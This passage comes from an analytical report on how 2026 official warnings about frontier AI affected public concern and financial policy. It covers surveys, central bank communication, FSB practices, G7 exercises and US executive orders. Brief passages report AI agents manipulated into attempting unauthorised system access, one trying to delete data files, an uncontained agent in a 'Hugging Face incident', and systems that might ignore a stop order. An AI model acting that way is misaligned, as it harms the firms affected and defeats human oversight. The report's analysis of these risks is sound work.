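| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
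| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines did change participants' beliefs, but only slightly. An average change of 0.28 points is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one point and the rest not changing. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of which headlines they had read.

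These results give the objection little support. Its best evidence is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not appear again in the larger third experiment. But the experiments measured people's worries, and critics are also concerned about politicians' time. A parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose between discussing extinction and biased software, even if readers can worry about both.

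A longer and more personal message may have a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared answers before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%. Estimates changed most among people who knew least about the subject. But these people had chosen to attend, and the typical attendee already put the risk at 50%. Some may also have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted.

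Warnings about more ordinary harms may work better on the general public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that concern rises when a message is about lost jobs, relationships or mental health. Some of the researchers came from organisations that want to mobilise the public, which gives them a practical reason to find out what works but also a stake in the answer. Their argument fits the ratings that Hoes and Gilardi collected. If it is right, Bailey's remark about convincing scams probably meant more to Daily Mail readers than the phrase "market confidence system-wide" would have.

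### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Very few people can judge for themselves whether AI could bring down a payment system. Political scientists call the positions that people take from politicians and experts "elite cues". *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a study of opinions on immigration, summarises research showing that these cues tend to work best when the issue is complex, when the audience knows little about it, and when the speaker seems to share the audience's beliefs.

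The topic of AI and finance clearly meets the first two conditions. Central bank governors may fail the third, because they belong to no party and many people don't know who they are. Politicians are more likely to meet it. In an American experiment that Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope published in 2019, many Republicans who were told that Donald Trump supported a policy supported it too, whether it was liberal or conservative. Trump's dismissal of an AI takeover as a hoax may therefore have influenced his supporters more than any financial stability report could.

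Experts' statements can change what people think experts believe without changing much else. In a 2015 study of 1,104 Americans, Sander van der Linden and colleagues told some participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Those participants' estimates of scientific agreement rose by about 13 percentage points, but their own worry and support for action rose much less. Similarly, people who hear that many central bankers fear AI-enabled attacks might learn what central bankers think but keep most of their own opinions.

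Support for rules can also rise without any change in how people see the speaker or the culprit. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) told Americans about political campaigns that used AI to deceive voters. This increased support for strict regulation, including a ban on AI development, but people did not think significantly worse of the party responsible. In one group of 1,477 respondents, who liked Republicans much more than Democrats, 40.69% agreed that powerful AI should be "stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being". The experiment was about elections, so it can't show how people would react to an attack on a bank, but it suggests that a concrete example of misuse can win support for rules that go well beyond that misuse.

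### Markets hear more than households do

Central banks have warned about financial stability for decades. In *Central Bank Communication on Financial Stability* (2014), Benjamin Born, Michael Ehrmann and Marcel Fratzscher studied how share prices moved after more than 1,000 reports, speeches and interviews by 37 central banks over 14 years. Prices tended to rise after optimistic reports and stay higher, while pessimistic reports had no such effect. Speeches and interviews had little effect in calm periods but moved markets during the 2007–10 crisis.

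If the same holds for AI, the Bank of England can publish a pessimistic report on AI debt with little risk of causing the crash it describes. Its governor's remarks during a crash could matter far more. But the same may not hold for AI, because the central banks in the study were mostly discussing whole financial systems. A few companies now account for much of the stock market, and a warning about their debts might affect their shares more directly. Investors may also have ignored pessimistic reports because they already knew what was in them.

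Share prices reflect the beliefs of investors, who pay for news about central banks, while most households don't. Michael Lamla and Dmitri Vinogradov (2019) surveyed American consumers shortly before and after the Federal Reserve's interest rate announcements. People were more likely to have heard news about the central bank afterwards, but their average beliefs about inflation and interest rates did not measurably change.

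How people hear a warning also matters. Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Michael Weber (2022) gave nearly 20,000 Americans different kinds of information about inflation. Those who read the Federal Reserve's own statement changed their forecasts about as much as those who were told its inflation target. A news article about the same meeting had about half the effect. The news article result is probably the most relevant to Bailey's G20 letter, which reached the public almost entirely through news articles, although people notice inflation every week, unlike a collapse of the payment system.

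The closest research to a study of official AI warnings is a 2021 experiment by Johannes Beutel, Norbert Metiu and Valentin Stockerl on central bank warnings about financial stability. People who received a warning thought a financial crisis was more likely and wanted to hold fewer risky investments. Financial warnings can therefore influence the public, at least briefly, if people read them.

Outside an experiment, few people will hear an official warning. If 10% of adults hear about one, and it makes 5% of them newly concerned, national concern rises by half a percentage point. A pollster would need to interview nearly 160,000 people before the warning and as many afterwards to detect a change that small reliably. The effect also may not last. Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, said in March 2026 that the public's attention to financial stability "can fade" because crises are rare.

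### Did concern rise after April 2026?

Polls found widespread worry about AI long before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The "more concerned" share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025.

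That pattern is evidence against the idea that central bankers lead public opinion. The big jump in the share came before most of them had said much about AI. The share then barely changed in 2024 and 2025, while the IMF, the FSB and the Bank of England all published warnings. The warnings could still have changed opinions about finance in particular, which Pew's question doesn't cover.

Other questions give very different levels of concern. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites two polls from 2023. YouGov found that 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction, while Reuters/Ipsos found that 61% of Americans believed AI posed risks to humanity. The 18-point gap is larger than most changes over time that researchers could expect to find. It probably comes mainly from the wording, because "risks to humanity" can mean much less than extinction.

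Survey results also depend on which answers people can choose. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* reviewed earlier polls and found that a large share of people say they are equally excited and concerned when given that option. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead used a seven-point scale from "Always an opportunity" to "Always a risk". People who expect both large benefits and large dangers have to choose the middle of that scale, as do people with no opinion.

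Comparing polls from before and after April 2026 is only useful if the question and the kind of respondents stay the same. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), published in November, found that 10% of its public sample had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, and compared this with 17% in a Pew report from 2025. But the two surveys reached different samples, and Pew had done its interviews in the summer of 2024. Favourable views were also much less common among the newer survey's AI practitioners (33%) than among Pew's experts (56%), which suggests that at least part of the gap comes from how the surveys were done.

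The importance that American midterm voters gave to AI and data centres is no clearer a guide, because it combines two subjects. A voter angry about electricity bills would have given the same answer as one afraid of cyberattacks. The Federal Reserve's repeated survey of market contacts did show a sharp rise in concern during 2026, but its few respondents are financial professionals, and many were probably thinking about share prices.

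This evidence is not enough to say confidently whether public concern about AI rose after April, let alone concern about its possible effects on banks. Even two matched polls of 1,000 people each could not reliably detect a change of less than about four percentage points, because a difference that small could easily be chance.

### Why timing can't show who changed people's minds

Even a clear rise in public concern would not show that officials caused it. Bailey's G20 letter came out on Monday 31 August. OpenAI published its "warning shot" post about Hugging Face the same day, Fitzgerald reported. The previous week, more than 100 companies, including Google and OpenAI, published a joint letter warning that AI-enabled attacks would become far more common, according to Gizmodo. More than 1,300 technology workers had also signed an open letter about the pace of AI development. A person who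 felt more worried on Tuesday could have been reacting to any of these, or to a news report that mentioned several of them.

The same problem is more severe for the April warnings. Officials spoke about Mythos because Anthropic had announced it, and the announcement could have alarmed the public as well as the officials. Public concern would then have risen alongside the official warnings even if nobody had heard them.

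The public can also influence officials. Bailey said he published his Daily Mail reply because of "strong public interest". If officials speak more when people are already worried, warnings will tend to coincide with high concern even if the warnings did not cause it.

Researchers could separate these explanations with an experiment. One group would read Bailey's letter, a second the "could crash" headline, a third the letter's text under the name of an AI executive, and a fourth something unrelated. Any difference in effect between the letter and the executive's version would show how much the speaker mattered. Researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points.

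*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) used a similar design to study whether people think differently about AI when articles describe it in human terms. Participants answered questions before and after reading a packet of articles. An extra group read about severe, large-scale dangers, to check whether a single reading session could change opinions at all. A study of official warnings would need a similar check, and would ideally question participants again a month later to see whether any change had lasted.

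## Do official warnings change policy?

Between May and October 2026, British, American and international authorities responded to frontier AI with statements, guidelines, planned exercises and orders. All of these came after official warnings, but also after the announcement of Claude Mythos, which could have prompted both the warnings and the measures.

Three questions help to separate these explanations. Did a warning come before the measure? Did the people who adopted the measure cite the warning, or at least the danger it described? Would the measure probably have come anyway, because officials had already planned it or because something else made it necessary?

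### Advice to British banks

On 15 May 2026 the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury published a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. They wrote that current models already had greater cyber abilities than a skilled practitioner, and worked faster and more cheaply. They also called frontier models a "step-change in capability". Ten days earlier, Singapore's digital ministry had told its Parliament that Mythos was not a step-change.

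The three authorities wanted boards to understand the risk and pay for defences against it. They said firms should repair software flaws faster and more often, deal with systems that suppliers no longer support, keep track of open-source code, and limit what an attacker could reach. Firms should also be able to recover quickly, and should consider whether they have enough insurance.

According to a footnote to the text on the FCA website, the note is "not intended to introduce new expectations". Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) nevertheless described it as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules. Those rules are binding, so a bank that ignored the note's advice and then suffered a long outage would probably find it harder to argue that it had complied with them.

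The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which brings together financial firms and authorities, followed with industry guidance on 4 June. It warned that firms might have to fix flaws in days instead of weeks, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). That would be hard for a bank with old software, but the guidance is not binding.

CMORG's guidance is weak evidence that official warnings had persuaded the industry. The Bank co-chairs CMORG with the trade body UK Finance, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped develop the text. Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026) described it as a consolidation of what industry and public authorities had already written. In July, Bailey told MPs about it as part of the Bank's response.

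Firmer requirements may come later. Bailey wrote in the same letter that the Bank and the Prudential Regulation Authority were about to consult on cyber risk management, and that the consultation would consider frontier AI. Britain's designations of critical third parties were binding, but the Treasury began preparing them before Mythos.

Supervisors elsewhere also wrote to firms or questioned them. New York's financial regulator sent firms a letter about frontier AI on 21 May, according to Covington's *Eight key considerations for lawyers addressing cyber risks posed by frontier AI* (2026). Sweden's regulator had begun an in-depth review of banks' and insurers' defences by October, according to Colliander's *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (2026). The European Central Bank's July demand was stricter than the British statement because it required each bank to produce plans by the end of October.

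### The FSB's twelve practices

In June the Financial Stability Board (FSB) proposed 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI, and published the final version on 15 October. Four of them concern how a firm governs AI as a whole. The other eight cover individual AI systems, from the first risk assessment through data, testing and human oversight to security and outside suppliers, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

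The FSB's sound practices are voluntary, and a firm can adapt them to its size and how it uses AI, but they could still become harder to ignore. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) expected them to influence supervisors and advised firms to compare their controls with them. If a supervisor asks a bank for its inventory of AI systems, the fact that the FSB only recommended keeping one won't help the bank much.

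The final version is tougher on AI agents than the draft. Firms should decide in advance when an agent must stop and ask for human approval, and supervise agents more closely where the risk is higher, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). For example, a bank might let an agent pay a regular supplier's £500 invoice but require approval to pay a new supplier or to make any payment above £10,000.

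The report also describes how a large life insurer found during testing that its AI agents could be manipulated into trying to enter systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files.

The spring's warnings probably did not produce the practices. The FSB said it had not developed them specifically for frontier models, although several would help with the risks those models pose, according to RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions*. Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve, who chairs the FSB committee responsible, described the planned final report as a "US G20 deliverable" that would help firms innovate and use AI responsibly. The FSB had been warning about AI in finance since 2024, and it probably needed more than the two months after Mythos to write 12 practices that so many countries could accept.

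Mythos did affect the result, though. Bowman said members had sped up their work because AI was changing so quickly, and Bailey told MPs that the practice on cyber risk included early lessons from frontier AI. The FSB, however, attributed the stronger passages on agents to feedback on the draft, growing interest from firms, and the distinct risks of agents.

### The G7's planned exercises

The G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Paris on 18 May with the heads of the IMF and the FSB (G7 communiqué, 2026). Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, told reporters the next day that "in light of recent developments in frontier AI models such as Mythos" they had agreed to strengthen the exchange of information (Mondo Visione, *Discussions On The Second Day Of The G7 Finance Ministers*, 2026). In June the G7 leaders asked finance ministers and governors to examine AI's risks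 and opportunities in finance, and called for regulators, banks and technology companies to coordinate (MLex, *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks*, 2026).

On 16 October, after another meeting in Bangkok, Katayama said the G7 would hold tabletop exercises on AI risks. In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an imagined crisis and decide what each would do, without touching any real system. They can discover that two central banks would give the public contradictory advice, or that nobody knows whom to call at a cloud company, but they can't find out whether a bank could rebuild its payment system.

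Ministers' commitment to the exercises is less clear than some headlines suggested. Sellers (2026), in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, wrote that finance ministers had signed off on them, and Colliander, citing Reuters, also reported that the meeting had decided to hold them. But the French presidency's communiqué said only that ministers and governors had "discussed" how frontier models affect cyber risk and how to strengthen collective preparedness. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7* concluded that the communiqué partly confirmed an earlier Financial Times report about the exercises. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reported that officials had set no date.

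The G7's Cyber Expert Group completed an exercise on 18 May, the day of the Paris meeting, simulating an attack on every G7 country. The US Treasury said it built on a similar exercise in 2024 and tested improvements that earlier simulations had identified. Preparing an exercise for seven countries' finance ministries, central banks and supervisors takes months, so work on this one almost certainly began before Mythos. The previous autumn, the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) had also told governments to watch the cyber risks of AI, including agents.

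The G7 would therefore probably have held another cyber exercise without the warnings, though they may have changed its subject and perhaps its date. Even the change of subject may be small, since Sellers thought the planned scenarios looked a lot like the cyber catastrophes that insurers had been modelling for years.

### Washington and the release of models

The strongest measures came from the United States and affected AI companies directly. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It directed federal agencies to expand their cyber defences quickly and set up voluntary coordination with AI companies on the deployment of frontier models, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order On Advanced AI Innovation And Security* (2026). Under the voluntary framework, the government could access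 a top model up to 30 days before release. The order expressly did not create a licence requirement, Lawfare reported.

Ten days later the Commerce Department stopped a release without a licensing law. It used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis called the result a licensing system in practice.

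There is little evidence that financial warnings led to the executive order. A legal analysis on Mondaq described the order as a response to concerns about Mythos and an OpenAI cyber model, and mentioned no warning from a finance official. The best evidence that financial concerns influenced the order is the anonymous claim that worries about payment systems drew Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent further into AI policy. The claim makes it plausible that these worries helped produce the order, but it concerns only his general role in AI policy.

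Even less evidence connects the export-control order with warnings from finance officials. European finance ministers had spent the spring asking for more access to Mythos, and the order reduced access for everyone.

Outsiders may not be able to settle the question soon. In early November the administration was refusing to release information on the voluntary framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the Treasury asked for particular tests or whether anyone checked what a model could do to a payment system.

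### Applying the three tests

Warnings about AI and cyber risk came before every measure in the table, so the first test does not distinguish between the measures. The other columns are more useful for comparing them.

| Measure in 2026 | Binding? | Danger officials cited | Would it have come anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British joint statement, 15 May | No new duties | Cyber abilities of frontier models | The advice probably, but not in May |
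| CMORG guidance, 4 June | No | Faster discovery and use of flaws | Probably, but later |
| US executive order, 2 June | Voluntary for AI companies | Security risks of advanced AI | Probably, because of Mythos |
| US export-control order, 12 June | Yes | No known financial reason | Probably, for reasons outside finance |
| FSB practices, June and October | No | Risks from firms' own use of AI, plus some frontier cyber risk | Probably |
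| G7 exercises, announced in October | No | Frontier AI and cyber risk | An exercise probably, an AI scenario less certainly |

The answers in the last column are judgements, because we can't know what would have happened in 2026 without the warnings. But agencies with no financial role also reacted to the models. On 22 June the heads of the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States called for an "urgent" focus on resilience because they expected frontier models to transform attack and defence within months, according to Inside Privacy's *Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies issue statement regarding AI related shifts*. They would have had the same reason to act without any warnings from central bankers. This suggests that the models, rather than the warnings, caused most of the response.

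Financial officials still influenced the form of that response. A cyber agency can warn banks in general terms to take AI seriously. The British statement connected that warning to rules supervisors already use to judge banks, and the ECB added a deadline. Without those steps, more banks would probably have treated Mythos as a problem for their IT departments.

The table provides little evidence that financial warnings lead to strong rules, since its only binding measure is the one with the weakest known link to finance.

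### How the description of a risk selects the remedy

The remedies were narrow partly because most of the warnings were about cyberattacks. Entman's definition of framing includes a suggested remedy, and in the official documents of 2026 the remedies closely follow the descriptions of the risk.

Officials who describe AI as a cyber threat recommend what security teams already do: patch flaws, control access, prepare backups and practise recovery. The British statement and the CMORG guidance are both examples. In this view, the attacker is someone outside the bank, so the bank's job is to keep attackers out and recover if one gets in.

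Officials who describe AI as a danger to markets ask how large the losses could be and who has borrowed too much, which leads to stress tests and limits on leverage. They can limit leverage by setting a minimum margin on loans. If a lender may advance no more than £98 against £100 of bonds, a fund must put up the other £2 itself, so it can hold bonds worth at most 50 times its own money. If the lender may advance only £95, the limit falls to 20 times. Such a rule makes forced selling less severe whether AI or something else starts the fall in prices, but it would not stop an attack on a payment system.

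Warnings about losing control of AI lead to tests before release, because it may be too late if people first discover that a system can ignore an order to stop when it does so. Bailey's September essay and the American framework both include tests of models, or access to them, before public release.

The Hugging Face incident can accurately be called either a cyberattack or a loss of control, but the two descriptions put the cost of the remedy on different companies. Officials who call it a cyberattack are likely to conclude that Hugging Face should have had stronger defences, while those who call it a loss of control are likely to conclude that OpenAI should have contained its agent.

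The FSB even changed one description because it suggested the wrong remedy. Its June draft recommended that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", which might lead a manager to give an agent a job description and a supervisor, then trust it more as it gains experience. In October the FSB removed the idea and wrote instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. An agent that has paid 1,000 invoices correctly may still do something with the next one that no employee would do, so there is good reason to set fixed points where it must ask for approval.

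Officials may instead choose descriptions of AI's risks that suit the powers they have. A bank supervisor can order a bank to improve its backups, so describing AI as a problem that backups can solve is convenient. The G7 offers some support for this. Four days after Katayama announced the finance ministers' exercises, the same countries' digital ministers discussed frontier AI at an online meeting. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that their chair's statement included the option of a high-level expert group. The finance and digital ministers came from the same governments and discussed the same technology, but they had different jobs and considered different responses.

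Bailey's statements suggest that how officials describe a risk also affects what they propose. His July letter on cyberattacks concentrated on patching and recovery, while his September essay on human control proposed testing models. His powers had not changed, but the essay described a danger that the tools he controlled could not address, and his proposal went beyond them.

### Do the warnings help the largest AI companies?

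Some critics think alarm about AI mostly benefits the companies that build it, through regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this charge against Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in November 2026 (Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026)).

Amodei called for new legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wanted mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposed a general pause.

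The charge is plausible because safety rules often have fixed costs. If it costs $20m to assess a new model, a company with $40bn in annual revenue spends 0.05% of it, while a company with $100m spends 20%. Investors might decide that the smaller company isn't worth funding. Large companies can also afford staff to advise the government on how the tests should work, which may lead to tests that suit their own models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September. Their support is consistent both with rules that favour big companies and with real worry about the risks.

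Financial warnings can help AI companies more directly, even if nobody passes a law. In their May statement, the British authorities told firms to consider AI-enabled defences that could work as fast as AI-driven attacks. The advice is sensible, since people cannot check thousands of flaws by hand, but a bank that follows it may buy those defences from the company whose model increased the danger.

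Legislators can answer part of Sacks's charge by exempting small developers, as the FRONTIER Act would by covering only the largest ones. Amodei's plan would also let the government block his own company's training, which would be a large risk to take just to keep out a start-up that was never going to build a frontier model. The proposed wait is harder to judge. If all American companies have to wait equally long, the leader keeps its advantage over them but loses ground to foreign companies that don't wait.

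Sacks's objection also applies to the system his own side runs. A well-connected company can probably influence officials more easily if they can hold back a model by private request, under a framework they won't publish, than if they have to follow a public law. Unlike the largest companies, which can ask, a small developer has no way of knowing which tests it will face.

Amodei's interest in the outcome is a reason to check his proposals carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong. Legislators could reduce the risk of capture by paying testers from public funds, publishing the standards, and stopping officials from moving straight into jobs at the companies they tested. A plan that left these matters to the companies would fit Sacks's description better.

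### What the financial measures leave alone

Other critics have the opposite complaint, that officials ask far too little of AI companies. The British statement, the CMORG guidance and the FSB practices are all addressed to financial firms. A bank that follows them fully will be safer, but AI companies can keep building more capable models.

Under this arrangement, an AI company earns money from a more capable model, while thousands of banks, and eventually their customers, pay for extra patching and backups, a cost economists call an externality. The usual remedy is to make the company that creates the risk pay for some of it, for example through legal liability or a duty to test, but financial regulators cannot impose either on an AI developer.

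There is already some evidence that banks may not be able to keep up. The FCA's *Frontier AI cyber resilience*, a review of how firms were preparing, reported that discovery of vulnerabilities was accelerating faster than firms' ability to respond. The main problem was whether firms had the people and processes to act on what the models found. The review introduced no new rules either. If each new model finds flaws faster than the last, banks will eventually be advised to patch faster than they safely can.

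Bailey seems to accept part of this criticism. In his August letter to the G20 he asked authorities to support safe and responsible model release, according to Compliance Alliance's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026), but he had no power to make them do so.

The American measures went further by giving the government a say in when a model came out, but they still mainly concerned release. A company that has to withdraw a model from its customers can use what it learned to train the next one, and a model can cause trouble before its release, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Amodei's proposal to let the government block risky training would go further than anything a financial authority suggested in 2026.

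The financial measures have one advantage over controls on AI companies in that they don't depend on where a dangerous model comes from. The US government cannot recall open-weight models, and a Chinese developer need not follow British advice on testing. A bank that can rebuild its systems from backups is better protected against any of these models, and also against an ordinary faulty software update.
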